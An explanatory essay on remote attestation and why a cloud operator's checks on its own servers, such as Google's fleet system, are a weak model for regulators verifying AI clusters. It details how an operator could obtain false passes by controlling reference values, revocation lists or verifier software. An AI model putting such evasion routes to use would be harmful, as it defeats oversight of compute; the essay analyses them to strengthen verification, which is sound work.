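# Why a cloud operator's checks on its own servers are a poor model for regulators verifying AI clusters

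## What remote attestation is and who takes part in it

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a computing device sends a signed report of its hardware identity and loaded software to a remote party, which checks the report before anyone relies on the device. A bank's server, for example, might refuse to exchange data with another machine until it passes this check. Large cloud companies, including Google, apply the procedure to their own servers before giving them work. Policy researchers have proposed that an outside authority use it to verify AI clusters, the thousands of linked processors on which companies train and run AI models. Whether the procedure also suits an authority that distrusts the machines' owner depends on how it works, and especially on who performs each step.

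Remote attestation uses hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function, written H, turns an input of any length, such as a program file, into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, a changed input gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build another input that gives a chosen string. In attestation, a measurement is the hash of a piece of software or configuration, which hardware records before or while the software loads. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm which key signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

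### One exchange, from nonce to verdict

The verifier, the party that checks the report, generates a fresh random number called a nonce and sends it to the device. The device contains a root of trust, the hardware component that holds the signing key and takes the first measurement. The root of trust signs the nonce together with the recorded measurements, and the device returns this signed set, called the evidence.

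The verifier then makes four checks. The signature must match the device's public key. That key must come with a chain of certificates that starts at the manufacturer's root certificate, which the verifier already has a copy of. Each certificate in the chain is a signed statement that the next key is genuine. The nonce in the reply must be the one the verifier sent. Each measurement must match its reference value, which is the measurement a correctly configured device would report. The verifier uses these checks to reach a verdict, usually pass or fail.

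The nonce prevents replay. Without it, as *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains, an attacker who had corrupted a machine could answer with an old report from before the corruption. But Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that a matching nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the measurements may be much older. A server that started up a month ago answers today's nonce with month-old measurements. Its state may have changed since then, and may change again a second after it signs.

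Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for AI work, is a commercial product that follows the same steps. Nvidia publishes few of the details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, extracted reports and certificates by intercepting functions in Nvidia's software. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip. The chip combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, which signs the reports. Different firmware should therefore produce a different attestation key. The permanent key certifies the attestation key.

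The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, two from the chip and three from the driver software. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. After these checks, it requests the report, which holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component. It then compares the hashes with Nvidia-signed lists of allowed values.

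A pass covers only what was hashed. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver module. According to the reply, the chip signs measurements of its own firmware, including firmware that the driver loads onto it, but Nvidia's attestation does not directly check the driver that runs on the host computer. The user concluded that a separate attestation of the host processor would have to cover that driver.

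### How measured boot records what a machine loaded

A computer starts in stages, each of which loads the next, and measured boot condenses the whole sequence into the value of a register. In PCs and servers that register commonly sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe its essential property: software cannot set the register directly and can only send a command to extend it. The TPM then computes

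new = H(old ‖ H(stage)),

where ‖ joins two strings end to end.

For example, a machine might boot in three stages: firmware S1, a bootloader S2 and an operating-system kernel S3. The register begins at a fixed value R0. Before the firmware runs, a small piece of code that nobody can rewrite after manufacture hashes the firmware and extends the register with the hash. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, and the bootloader for the kernel. If an attacker changes one byte of the bootloader, S2 becomes S2′.

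| After | Intended software | One byte changed in the bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | R1 = H(R0 ‖ H(S1)) | R1, unchanged |
| Bootloader | R2 = H(R1 ‖ H(S2)) | R2′ = H(R1 ‖ H(S2′)), which differs from R2 |
| Kernel | R3 = H(R2 ‖ H(S3)) | R3′ = H(R2′ ‖ H(S3)), which differs from R3 |

Both machines load the same kernel, but their final register values differ because each value depends on all the measurements before it. *BootKeeper* (2019) gives the general rule that a register reaches a given value only through the same measurements in the same order.

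The altered bootloader cannot erase the evidence that it was changed. The firmware recorded H(S2′) before the bootloader ran, so to bring the register back to R3 the attacker would have to find a string x for which H(R2′ ‖ x) = R3, which is infeasible if the hash function is sound. The bootloader could start a malicious kernel and record the hash of the genuine one, but the register's value would still reflect the altered bootloader. However, no earlier stage measures the code that takes the first measurement, so anyone able to replace that code could enter whatever values the verifier expects.

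The final value shows that something changed, but not what, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists each measurement. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) describes how a verifier checks the TPM's signature on the register values, compares the log entries with the hashes of known components, and recomputes the chain from the log to see whether it ends at the signed values. The paper also traces what Linux systems measured under successive versions of systemd, a widely used start-up program, between 2020 and 2025, and reports wide divergence and no common pattern. A verifier therefore needs someone to supply reference values for the exact configuration it is checking.

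Measured boot does not stop anything from running, so a machine with malicious firmware will start and work, but its report will contain the wrong hash. If measured boot is used alone, any response has to come from whoever reads the report. Manufacturers can combine it with verified boot, a separate mechanism that checks the signature on each stage and usually halts the machine when a signature is bad.

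### The roles in RFC 9334

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, defines shared names for the participants. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document that sets out a vocabulary but doesn't prescribe a particular protocol. The table matches its main roles to a practical case in which a tenant (a customer that runs its own software on a cloud company's servers) checks an Nvidia GPU.

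| Role | Task | Who holds it in the GPU case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The GPU |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with reference values under a set of rules and issues the verdict, which RFC 9334 calls an attestation result | Nvidia's online service, or checking software that the tenant runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The tenant |
| Endorser | Vouches, usually as the manufacturer, that the device can measure and sign reliably | Nvidia |
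| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements of a correctly configured device | Nvidia |

RFC 9334 expressly allows one organisation to hold several roles, and Nvidia can hold three in this case. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* shows that the company hosts the reference values and offers the service that compares evidence with them. The certificates used to authenticate the chip also trace back to Nvidia. In its introduction to the reference-value service, Nvidia says that hosting the values itself improves security because it keeps them outside the customer's own infrastructure, which an attacker may have compromised.

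Where those values are kept matters as much as how strong the signatures are. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify the reference values or the verifier's rules destroys the integrity of the process. They give the job of writing those rules to another role, the verifier owner. Whether a server passes therefore always depends on who wrote the rules and who supplied the reference values.

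Evidence can also reach the verifier by two routes, which RFC 9334 calls the passport model and the background-check model. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed verdict and presents that verdict to relying parties, much as a traveller shows a border guard a passport rather than the birth certificate used to obtain it. In the background-check model, the device gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier it trusts. A relying party in the passport model may never see a measurement, so it has to trust the verifier's work.

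Someone must also be able to act on the result. According to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies the TPM, a verifier must have privileges it can grant or withhold, and one that only writes results to a log nobody reads adds no security. A cloud company can refuse to assign work to a server that fails attestation. A regulator, meaning here any outside authority from a national agency to a treaty inspectorate, would have to use other means, such as licences or penalties.

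### Why regulators want such reports from AI chips

Export control is the most immediate reason. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials could reliably tell who held the chips after export. It describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. A signed report tying a particular chip to its location would make such a scheme harder to hide.

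The controls now cover use as well as possession. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access, which it describes as a way to stop buyers from getting round the export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. To enforce the rule, officials need to know whose work a chip is doing, which they cannot learn from its serial number and location.

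Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion. The March 2026 committee text leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). In mid-November 2026 the bill was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, location signals and "company attestations". The last phrase appears to mean a firm's own assurance, not a signed report from a device. Nvidia will require GPU cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

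Remote attestation could also support reporting rules. CNAS suggested that hardware could report how much computing power a developer had used, so that the developer could show compliance without handing over code or data. Its example was the reporting requirements of Executive Order 14110, which are no longer in force, but the idea applies to any similar rule. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, extends the idea to security requirements, so that AI companies could prove their compliance "moment to moment".

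Agreements between states would be the most demanding use of remote attestation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that no agreement to restrict dangerous AI development is viable without verification, because each party has strong incentives to cheat, especially if it believes the others are cheating. Aarne's examples of what states might verify include the deployment of a particular model with particular safeguards, which is a claim about running software and goes well beyond the identity of a chip.

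When a cloud company checks its own servers, it is the operator, meaning the party that runs them, and it is looking for intruders and faults. Its verifier sees every raw measurement. A regulator has to treat the operator as the suspect, and the operator may keep the measurements secret and hand over only verdicts.

The regulator may also have neither physical access to the machines nor the operator's records, while the operator's own checks rely on both. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a cloud verifier's policy can cover whether a device came from an approved vendor, moved through the supply chain as expected and sits in the right data centre, because the operator controls all of these. Physical access matters because someone who has a device can attack it in a number of ways. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a verifier may for this reason trust devices on its owner's premises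 but not devices that belong to others.

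## How a cloud operator checks its own servers

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) is the most detailed public account of how a cloud company attests its own servers. It describes, as of May 2024, the system Google uses to decide whether a server may receive jobs and user data. Andersen presented the system for Google in *Platform Integrity Attestation at Scale* (2021) and said its main goal was recovery from firmware vulnerabilities at scale. The system had to work across a very large fleet of increasingly complex machines without interrupting the services running on them.

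### Several roots of trust in one machine

A modern server contains several processors that each load their own software. Besides the main processor (CPU), it may have GPUs and a SmartNIC, a network card with its own processors. If only the CPU had a root of trust, malicious firmware on the network card might never appear in a report. Google therefore gives many machines several roots of trust, each responsible for one part. For example, one might measure the software that the CPU booted, while another measures the software that the SmartNIC booted. Google calls such machines disaggregated.

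Many of these roots of trust are Titan chips, which Google designs itself. Google's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) explains that Titan sits between a processor and the memory that holds its boot firmware. When the power comes on, Titan checks the firmware's signature before it lets the processor start. Titan combines measured boot with verified boot.

Each Titan chip gets its identity in a secure room at the factory, with no people present. The chip generates a random secret, burns it into its own fuses and derives a public key from it. A provisioning device signs a record that contains the public key, and Google stores the record in a registry. When a server joins Google's network, Google looks up its Titan key in this registry, and the check fails if Google never registered the chip.

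### The policy for each machine

Google's control plane, the software that manages the fleet, keeps two records about every machine. The first, the hardware model, lists the roots of trust the machine should contain. Google creates this model when it assembles or repairs the machine, and the control plane updates it when staff swap or upgrade parts. The second record lists the software the machine should run and which root of trust should measure each piece.

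The control plane uses these records to write and sign an attestation policy, which lists the machine's expected components and reference values. Google generates a new policy whenever the intended hardware or software changes.

| Entry in the policy | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Root certificate for each root of trust | Lets the verifier check the signature on that component's reports |
| Hardware identity | Confirms that this is the particular chip Google expects, and not another of the same model |
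| Firmware identity | Gives the firmware version that the root of trust itself should run |
| Expected measurements for each boot stage | Supply the reference values |
| Name and physical location in the machine | Let automated repair systems find the part |
| Revocation serial number, one for the whole policy | Lets Google withdraw the policy later |

Suppose a technician replaces a failed network card. The new card has a different hardware identity, so the machine would fail under its old policy even if the card and its firmware were genuine. The control plane updates the hardware model, signs a new policy and revokes the old one. If an intruder made the same swap, nobody would update the model, so the machine would fail. The two cards could send identical reports, and Google could tell the authorised swap from the intrusion only from its repair records.

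Repairs can also bring old firmware into the fleet. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and other Google engineers, notes that a spare part may sit in storage for years. Its firmware may then predate the key that signs current releases, so the part will reject the newest update. The engineers suggest updating the part through a series of intermediate releases, or signing new releases with the old key as well.

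A matching measurement confirms which software a machine loaded, but it cannot show that the software is free of malicious code. Google acknowledges that attestation is only as good as the infrastructure that builds the software, and says it has invested heavily in protecting its build process.

### Storing and revoking policies

Google stores each signed policy on the machine it describes. An intruder who controls the machine could edit the file, but the signature would no longer match. Swapping in another machine's policy would not work either, because it lists different hardware identities.

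Google's job scheduler, which assigns work to machines, also acts as the verifier, and Google holds it to strict uptime targets. Google therefore has the scheduler fetch the policy from the machine it is about to check. If the scheduler had to fetch every policy from a central database, a failure of that database could stop Google from assigning work.

Storing the policy on the machine creates a risk of rollback. An intruder could reinstall last month's vulnerable firmware and last month's policy. That policy's signature would still be valid, and its reference values would match the firmware. Google prevents this with the revocation serial number, which the scheduler checks against a list of withdrawn policies.

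The scheduler keeps that list on its own machine too. Google sends updates in the background and can send them quickly in an emergency. The public keys that authenticate policies come with the operating system, so the scheduler can check a policy without contacting another service.

Joyner and colleagues explain why engineers might prefer local lists to a central revocation service. If the central service goes down, so does every system that depends on it. Engineers then feel pressure to let systems "fail open", meaning that they accept credentials without checking whether they have been revoked. An attacker who overloaded the service could then reuse old credentials for as long as the overload lasted. A server with a local list continues to use the latest information it has. The drawback is delay, since a server that has missed an update may still accept something that Google has withdrawn.

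Google's internal encryption protocol, ALTS, uses a compact certificate revocation list. According to Joyner and colleagues, the list consists of ranges of valid and revoked serial numbers, and ALTS certificates have no expiry dates. A faulty clock therefore cannot bring an old certificate back into use or disable a good one.

One bad update to a revocation list could cause an outage by revoking every credential in the fleet. Using login keys as their example, Joyner and colleagues propose that each server reject any list that would revoke its own credentials. Every server would then ignore a list that revoked everything. An attacker could do the most damage by revoking the credentials of half the machines, which would leave the other half working.

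### Challenging a machine

Before assigning work, the scheduler retrieves the machine's policy and checks its signature and serial number. It then sends each root of trust a request with a fresh nonce. The requests pass through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor on the server board that staff and software use to manage the machine remotely. The BMC also collects and returns the signed replies.

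The roots of trust connect to the rest of the machine in different ways, including PCIe, SPI and USB. The BMC acts as a go-between, so the scheduler does not need to handle each kind of connection. The BMC does not hold the keys that sign the reports, so an intruder who took it over could block or corrupt a report but could not forge one that passed.

The scheduler then checks the signature, certificates, nonce and measurements. The policy supplies the root certificates, the expected chip and firmware identities, and the reference values.

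In RFC 9334's terms, the scheduler is both the verifier and the relying party. Google supplies the reference values and writes the rules for comparing them. It is also the endorser for Titan chips, though other manufacturers may vouch for their own components.

### A pass and a failure

A machine that passes receives short-lived credentials over a secure connection. Google requires these credentials for any meaningful job that uses networked services. The machine can then, for example, run virtual machines for Google Cloud customers or process images for Google Photos.

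If the machine fails, Google gives it no customer jobs until it passes. Google's repair system receives an alert and automatically tries to reimage the machine, replacing its installed software with a fresh copy. When failures rise during a software rollout, automation halts the rollout before it can disable more machines and alerts reliability engineers. If reimaging does not solve the problem, Google returns to the previous software version or releases a corrected one.

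Google says that malicious activity can cause failures but that most come from bugs in software rollouts, though it gives no percentages. The explanation is plausible because the policy describes what a machine should run, and a rollout changes what it does run. If the two don't match, the machine fails even though nobody has tampered with it.

Google's automatic limits on rollouts also fit its experience with human error. Joyner and colleagues cite an internal analysis of outages from 2015 to 2018. A meaningful fraction of those outages, though not most, came from one person acting without any engineering or procedural check.

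Boot measurements cannot reveal changes made after a machine has started, so Google also monitors files on running machines. In the system Joyner and colleagues describe, each machine keeps a list of its files with a cryptographic checksum for each. A central service compares these lists with the software assigned to the machine and records any differences. Automation then corrects them, whether they came from a random disk error, a faulty rollout or an intruder. The central record remains after the repair, so investigators can use it later.

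### Credentials that depend on a correct boot

Google has a second control that does not require a verifier to read measurements. According to Google (2024), each machine needs a credential, made up of a key pair and a certificate signed by Google, to communicate with others in the fleet. Google encrypts the credential with a key from the machine's Titan chip, and Titan will use that key only if the machine has booted the intended software.

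When Google fixes a vulnerability in the operating-system kernel, it issues every machine a new credential tied to the corrected version and revokes the old one. A machine that still runs the vulnerable kernel cannot decrypt its new credential, so it cannot take part in the fleet until Google's automation repairs it. Google calls this implicit attestation, because a machine's ability to use the credential is evidence that it booted correctly.

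The same method works for flaws in Titan's own firmware. Titan's hardware derives a different key for each firmware version, and each version can obtain its own key and the keys of earlier versions, but not those of later ones. If version 7 fixes a flaw in version 6, Google ties the new credentials to the version 7 key. A chip that still runs version 6 cannot decrypt them.

### Microsoft's response to a failed server

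Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes a similar system for the Azure cloud. Each Azure cluster has its own Host Attestation Service, which runs in a locked-down environment and compares a server's boot log with a policy. The service checks, for example, that debugging is off and that the server has the correct lists of trusted and revoked software signatures. A server that passes receives credentials that only it can decrypt.

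Microsoft instead blocks all communication with a server that fails a check and opens an incident. Investigators look for the cause and for signs of compromise, and Microsoft repairs the server and considers readmitting it only after they finish. Google's automatic reimaging should return capacity to service sooner, but Joyner and colleagues warn that cleaning up too early can alert intruders that they have been noticed. Both companies can choose their response because they own the servers and can examine them.

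### Changes since May 2024

Google has since extended attestation deeper into its hardware. In September 2024 it described Titanium, a wider security architecture that combines Titan with Caliptra, an open-source root of trust built into processors and accelerators. According to Google (2024), a server does not enter production if its attestation record differs from the intended hardware and software.

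The extension has covered Google's own AI chips, TPUs, since their sixth generation. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that processes requests from users' phones on these chips and aims to keep the data from Google's staff. Google gives each server credentials only after checking its attestation against "internal reference values". It has published hashes of the service's software and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. When the service launched in November 2025, the attestation of the underlying machines was still internal.

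Google's model of its hardware has also become more formal. *Managing and Securing Google's Fleet of Multi-Node Servers*, a talk by Mogul (2026) based on a paper of the same title by Hanley, Skinnemoen and colleagues (2026), described how Google now builds complex servers from units called arenas. Each arena has a group of processors, a controller that manages them and a root of trust that can verify the controller. Google represents the structure of each server explicitly, which lets it automate much of the management software. Mogul said the alternative, writing ever more elaborate software for each new design, had produced fragile systems and a lot of work.

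Hardware from other companies is harder to include. In a talk summary published by the Trusted Computing Group, two Google engineers acknowledge that only Google's infrastructure can use Titan's specialised features, through proprietary interfaces, and call this a problem when Google wants to adopt off-the-shelf hardware. Google's *PINT (Platform Integrity)*, an open project for shared formats and protocols, has been read-only since April 2024, but work on common standards continues elsewhere. The CHIPS Alliance (2026), an industry group, listed an October 2026 talk by Google and AMD engineers on a specification that would let operators and tenants install their own identity certificates on devices.

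Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an arrangement to run some of Apple's AI services on Google Cloud. Apple keeps its own ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the service, and nobody can alter or remove earlier entries. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

### What the design takes for granted

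Google built these controls to stop individual wrongdoers. Its account of Titanium lists as threats rogue employees with physical or software access and outsiders who break in remotely. Google limits what any one person can do by requiring more than one person to approve administrative actions.

Google also protects its data centres with fences, biometric checks, metal detectors and laser intrusion detection. Inside, it opens secure rack enclosures only to staff with an approved, time-limited reason.

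*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) concludes that the controls on Google's Private AI Compute service would not stop Google itself from deciding to deceive someone. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the service, and ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the work. They found strong protection against malicious insiders. However, the servers trust one another on the basis of signed tokens from Borg Prime, a central Google system that checks their attestation. Google "as a whole organization" could make Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to modified servers. The reviewers considered some such power unavoidable when one company builds and runs the hardware.

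The fleet system works under five conditions, all of which Google can largely secure for itself.

| Condition | Why the design needs it | How Google meets it |
|---|---|---|
| An honest author of the policy | The scheduler accepts whatever a valid policy lists as correct | Google writes the policies and limits what any one employee can change |
| A complete inventory | The scheduler can check only the machines and components that Google has recorded | Google registers Titan chips at manufacture and keeps a hardware model of each machine |
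| Guarded buildings | An intruder with physical access could tamper with the hardware that produces the reports | Google restricts entry to its data centres and to individual racks |
| Access to repair records | A legitimate replacement and an unauthorised one can produce the same change in a report | The control plane updates the hardware model after each repair |
| Control over who gets work | A failed check protects users only if someone acts on it | Google withholds jobs and credentials until the machine passes |

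## What changes when the operator is the party under suspicion

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) cites Google's checks as evidence that much of the technology for regulating AI chips already exists. It lists them among widely used security functions, along with those that keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone. But it also warns that engineers must harden these functions before anyone relies on them in adversarial settings, and it counts companies that try to evade regulations as adversaries.

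### Who gains from a false pass

In all three arrangements below, the operator owns the servers that produce the reports. The arrangements differ in who checks the reports, who acts on the verdict, and who would profit if a bad machine passed.

| | An operator checks itself | A tenant checks a cloud | A regulator checks an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | The operator's servers | The operator's servers, running the tenant's software | The operator's servers |
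| Verifier | The operator | The tenant, or a service that the operator or a chip maker runs | The operator if it hands over only verdicts, otherwise the regulator or a third party |
| Relying party | The operator | The tenant | The regulator |
| Who gains from a false pass | An intruder | An intruder, or an operator that wants the tenant's data | The operator, and any tenant that shares in the breach |

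An operator that faked its own checks would harm itself. If Google altered its scheduler so that every server passed, servers with malicious firmware would receive customers' data and working credentials, and the resulting breach would hurt Google. An employee working for an intruder might still gain from faking the checks.

A regulator's check reverses the incentive for an operator that has broken the rules. If a company rents chips to a customer without the licence that the law requires, a false pass protects the rent, while an honest failure could bring a penalty. An operator that cares only about money gains by cheating when

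G > C + pL,

where G is the value of hiding the breach, C is the cost of faking the report, p is the probability that the regulator finds out, and L is the loss if it does. If faking costs nothing and the penalty is five times the gain, cheating pays whenever the chance of detection is below one in five. When an operator checks only itself, G is zero or negative, so it has no reason to cheat however easy cheating would be.

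In the chip trade, G can be very large. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers were willing to pay almost any price for AI servers. Attestation can deter cheating by raising C, since a chip's signature is hard to forge. But under Google's design, an operator could get a false pass without forging anything.

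### What the operator controls without breaking any cryptography

An operator that holds the policy-signing key decides which software counts as correct. To run forbidden software, it could list that software's hash as a reference value and sign the policy. The chip would report the software accurately, the hashes would match and the machine would pass. The regulator therefore has to approve the reference values and sign the policy with a key the operator does not hold.

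Signing every policy would be a lot of work for a regulator, because Google generates a new one whenever a machine's intended hardware or software changes. Examining each policy could delay urgent security fixes, but if the regulator signed them in bulk, it would be approving software it had never looked at. A specialist auditor could examine the policies instead, provided that the regulator appoints it.

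An operator that controls the revocation lists can keep an old policy valid. If a firmware version turned out to let users hide their work, the operator could leave the matching policy off the list, and machines with that firmware would keep passing. An operator could also add its own key to the set that authenticates policies, and the verifier would then accept policies the regulator had never seen. The regulator therefore needs to maintain both the revocation lists and the set of accepted keys. It could still store them locally, as Google does, as long as the copies are on a machine the regulator controls.

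The machine records are harder to hand over, because the operator's technicians carry out the repairs and know which part went where. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that admits only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A laptop missing from the company's list gets no access, so the omission does little harm. But if a cloud operator left a rack of chips out of its records, the regulator would not know to challenge those chips.

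The operator must still supply the records, but the regulator needs an independent list to compare them with. That list could be a registry that tracks each chip from the factory to its disposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers such a registry feasible in the near term.

The verifier's software is the simplest thing to tamper with, since an operator could change it to pass any evidence. Attestation research usually rules this out by assumption. *TrustMee* (2026), for example, treats the evidence, the manufacturer's endorsements and even the code that interprets them as potentially hostile, but assumes that the attacker does not control the computer on which the verifier runs. A regulator can make the same assumption only if it runs the verifier itself or chooses who does.

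Google already lets cloud customers choose a verification service run by Intel, which Intel describes as "operator independent attestation". Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the relying party, here the regulator, could instead require the verifier to prove its own state by attestation first. The verifier could then stay in the operator's building, but the regulator would have to supply the reference values for the verifier's software.

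### Confidential computing as a precedent

Confidential computing seems a closer precedent than Google's fleet system because it already treats the operator as a possible threat. Hardware isolation and encryption keep a tenant's code and data from the operator, and the tenant can check both by attestation. A hospital, for example, could process patient records on rented servers while the hardware keeps the records encrypted in memory. Before sending them, the hospital would use a signed report to confirm that its own software is running in the isolated environment.

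Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil have published designs for AI services that keep users' requests private even from the company running the service. When a user starts a session, software on the user's device verifies the server's attestation and then opens an encrypted connection to the isolated environment. In June 2026 Gloria Z, writing for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that an auditor could carry out nearly the same verification without seeing anyone's data, and that a company could let the auditor request attestations from all its deployments.

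A regulator could then require the attested software to include certain functions, such as safety filters or a log of the computing power used. Companies already have a commercial reason to build most of the system because customers want privacy, so a regulator would only have to add its own requirements.

Cloud operators' checks on their own servers are a good reason to reuse the software and protocols, but they are weaker evidence that the checks would withstand a hostile operator, because tenants still place some trust in the cloud company. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a study of isolated virtual machines, assumes that the company's software may be hostile but that its physical infrastructure is trustworthy. CNAS likewise found that companies do not typically design commercial versions of these technologies to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

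Tenants may even let the operator decide whether an attestation passes. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* lists Google's own service among the possible verifiers, along with Intel's and one the customer builds.

A tenant also chooses the software. The hospital knows what its program does, so it only needs to check that the hash matches. A regulator would receive the hash of a program that someone else wrote. Gloria Z describes the two tasks as close but not identical, because the auditor must also establish what the program does.

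The auditor would have to review the source code and then confirm that the running program came from it. The most reliable way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the same source and get an identical file. Few programs allow this yet, and an AI company may want to keep parts of its code secret. Even a thorough review would not show whether other software was running beside the attested program.

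The tenant's greatest advantage is that it has something the server needs. In the first four use cases in RFC 9334, the relying party controls something the attester needs, such as access to a network, an AI model or confidential data. The hospital can withhold its records, or the key that decrypts them, until the server passes. If the cloud company refuses to attest, it doesn't get the hospital's business.

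A regulator has no such secret to withhold. The operator already has the chips, the electricity and the model, so the machines keep working after a failed check or a refusal to report. CNAS proposed operating licences, under which a security module on the chip would regularly need a new licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator, and would disable the chip if it didn't get one. Ansari warns that many countries would reject this, because it would give a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, control over everyone else's computers.

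In safety testing, an auditor does have some of a tenant's advantages. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that an AI company and an auditor load agreed test code and data into an isolated environment, which runs the tests and publishes signed results. The auditor knows the code and can keep its test questions secret, so the company cannot train the model to pass them. The results include a hash of the model, and users can later check that they are talking to the audited model. Confidential computing is a good precedent for this limited task, but the results cover only one model and don't show what the company's other machines are doing.

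### When the tenant and the operator are on the same side

Confidential computing protects tenants who want accurate information about the servers running their software. A tenant training a forbidden model wants the regulator's checks to pass, and so does an operator that earns money from the work. The tenant can write the software, publish its hash as the reference value and confirm that the operator is running it unaltered. Every check would succeed because the tenant and the operator are cooperating.

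The November 2026 rule on remote access gives cloud companies and their customers a reason to hide the customer's work from the regulator. If a customer with a Chinese parent company rents restricted chips through an intermediary, the customer gets the computing power and the cloud company gets the fees. The encryption that keeps the customer's work from the cloud company would also keep it from the regulator, and the cloud company could truthfully say it had no way to see what the customer was doing.

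An AI developer that trains models in its own data centre is both tenant and operator, so nobody outside the company has a reason to check the machines. Gloria Z acknowledges that the parties in a governance setting may be one entity or may be more likely to collude. Users of a public chatbot have devices that can check the servers they connect to, but an internal training run has no outside users, so the regulator would have to issue its own challenges and decide for itself which software was acceptable.

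### A careless firm, a smuggler and a state

An operator could object that this level of suspicion is excessive, since most regulated companies cooperate and those that lie to the authorities risk prosecution. Governments already rely on that cooperation. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all depended on companies' own figures for computing power, and none has an independent technical way to verify them.

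The objection holds for a careless firm, one that lets its firmware go out of date or loses track of a server but does not try to deceive anyone. Such a firm gains nothing from a false pass, and a failed check alerts it to a fault it wants to fix. Google's system suits this case well because Google uses it mostly to catch mistakes. A regulator could accept a careless firm's own verdicts and audit a sample of them.

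However, some established companies will be dishonest. The commercial adversaries in Ansari's analysis alter poorly protected firmware or disguise their workloads to avoid licensing costs and reporting rules. The threat of prosecution deters them only if the regulator has a realistic chance of catching them, and an operator that controls the verifier can make that chance very small.

A smuggler has more to gain and may be harder to punish. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. According to Fox News, the indictment alleges that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty in October. The four counts included conspiracy to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super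 Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) put the scheme at $2.5 billion and reported that another defendant, Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges.

Attestation would make this kind of deception harder. A non-working replica has no chip key, so it cannot sign a nonce. The smuggler would need to use a key extracted from a real server or forward the challenge to the real server. Forwarding could work wherever that server was, because a signature alone does not reveal location.

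Prosecution is a less dependable safeguard. The authorities caught Sun, but the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* described the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, as a fugitive. A smuggler who works through shell companies can also abandon them when investigators arrive.

The objection fails when the adversary is a state. A government that secretly breaks an agreement will not prosecute the operators who helped it, and it can order them to lie. It may also have had physical access to the machines before any inspector arrived, and may be able to pressure chip makers. Ansari considers the gravest threat from a state to be a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run. An inspectorate that held the signing key, the revocation lists and the verifier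 would still depend on the company that made the chips, which may be based in a rival country.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore expects that rival states would struggle to gain mutual confidence in existing chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues likewise judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but think they could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would require new, single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had verified.

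## Physical control of the chips and their keys

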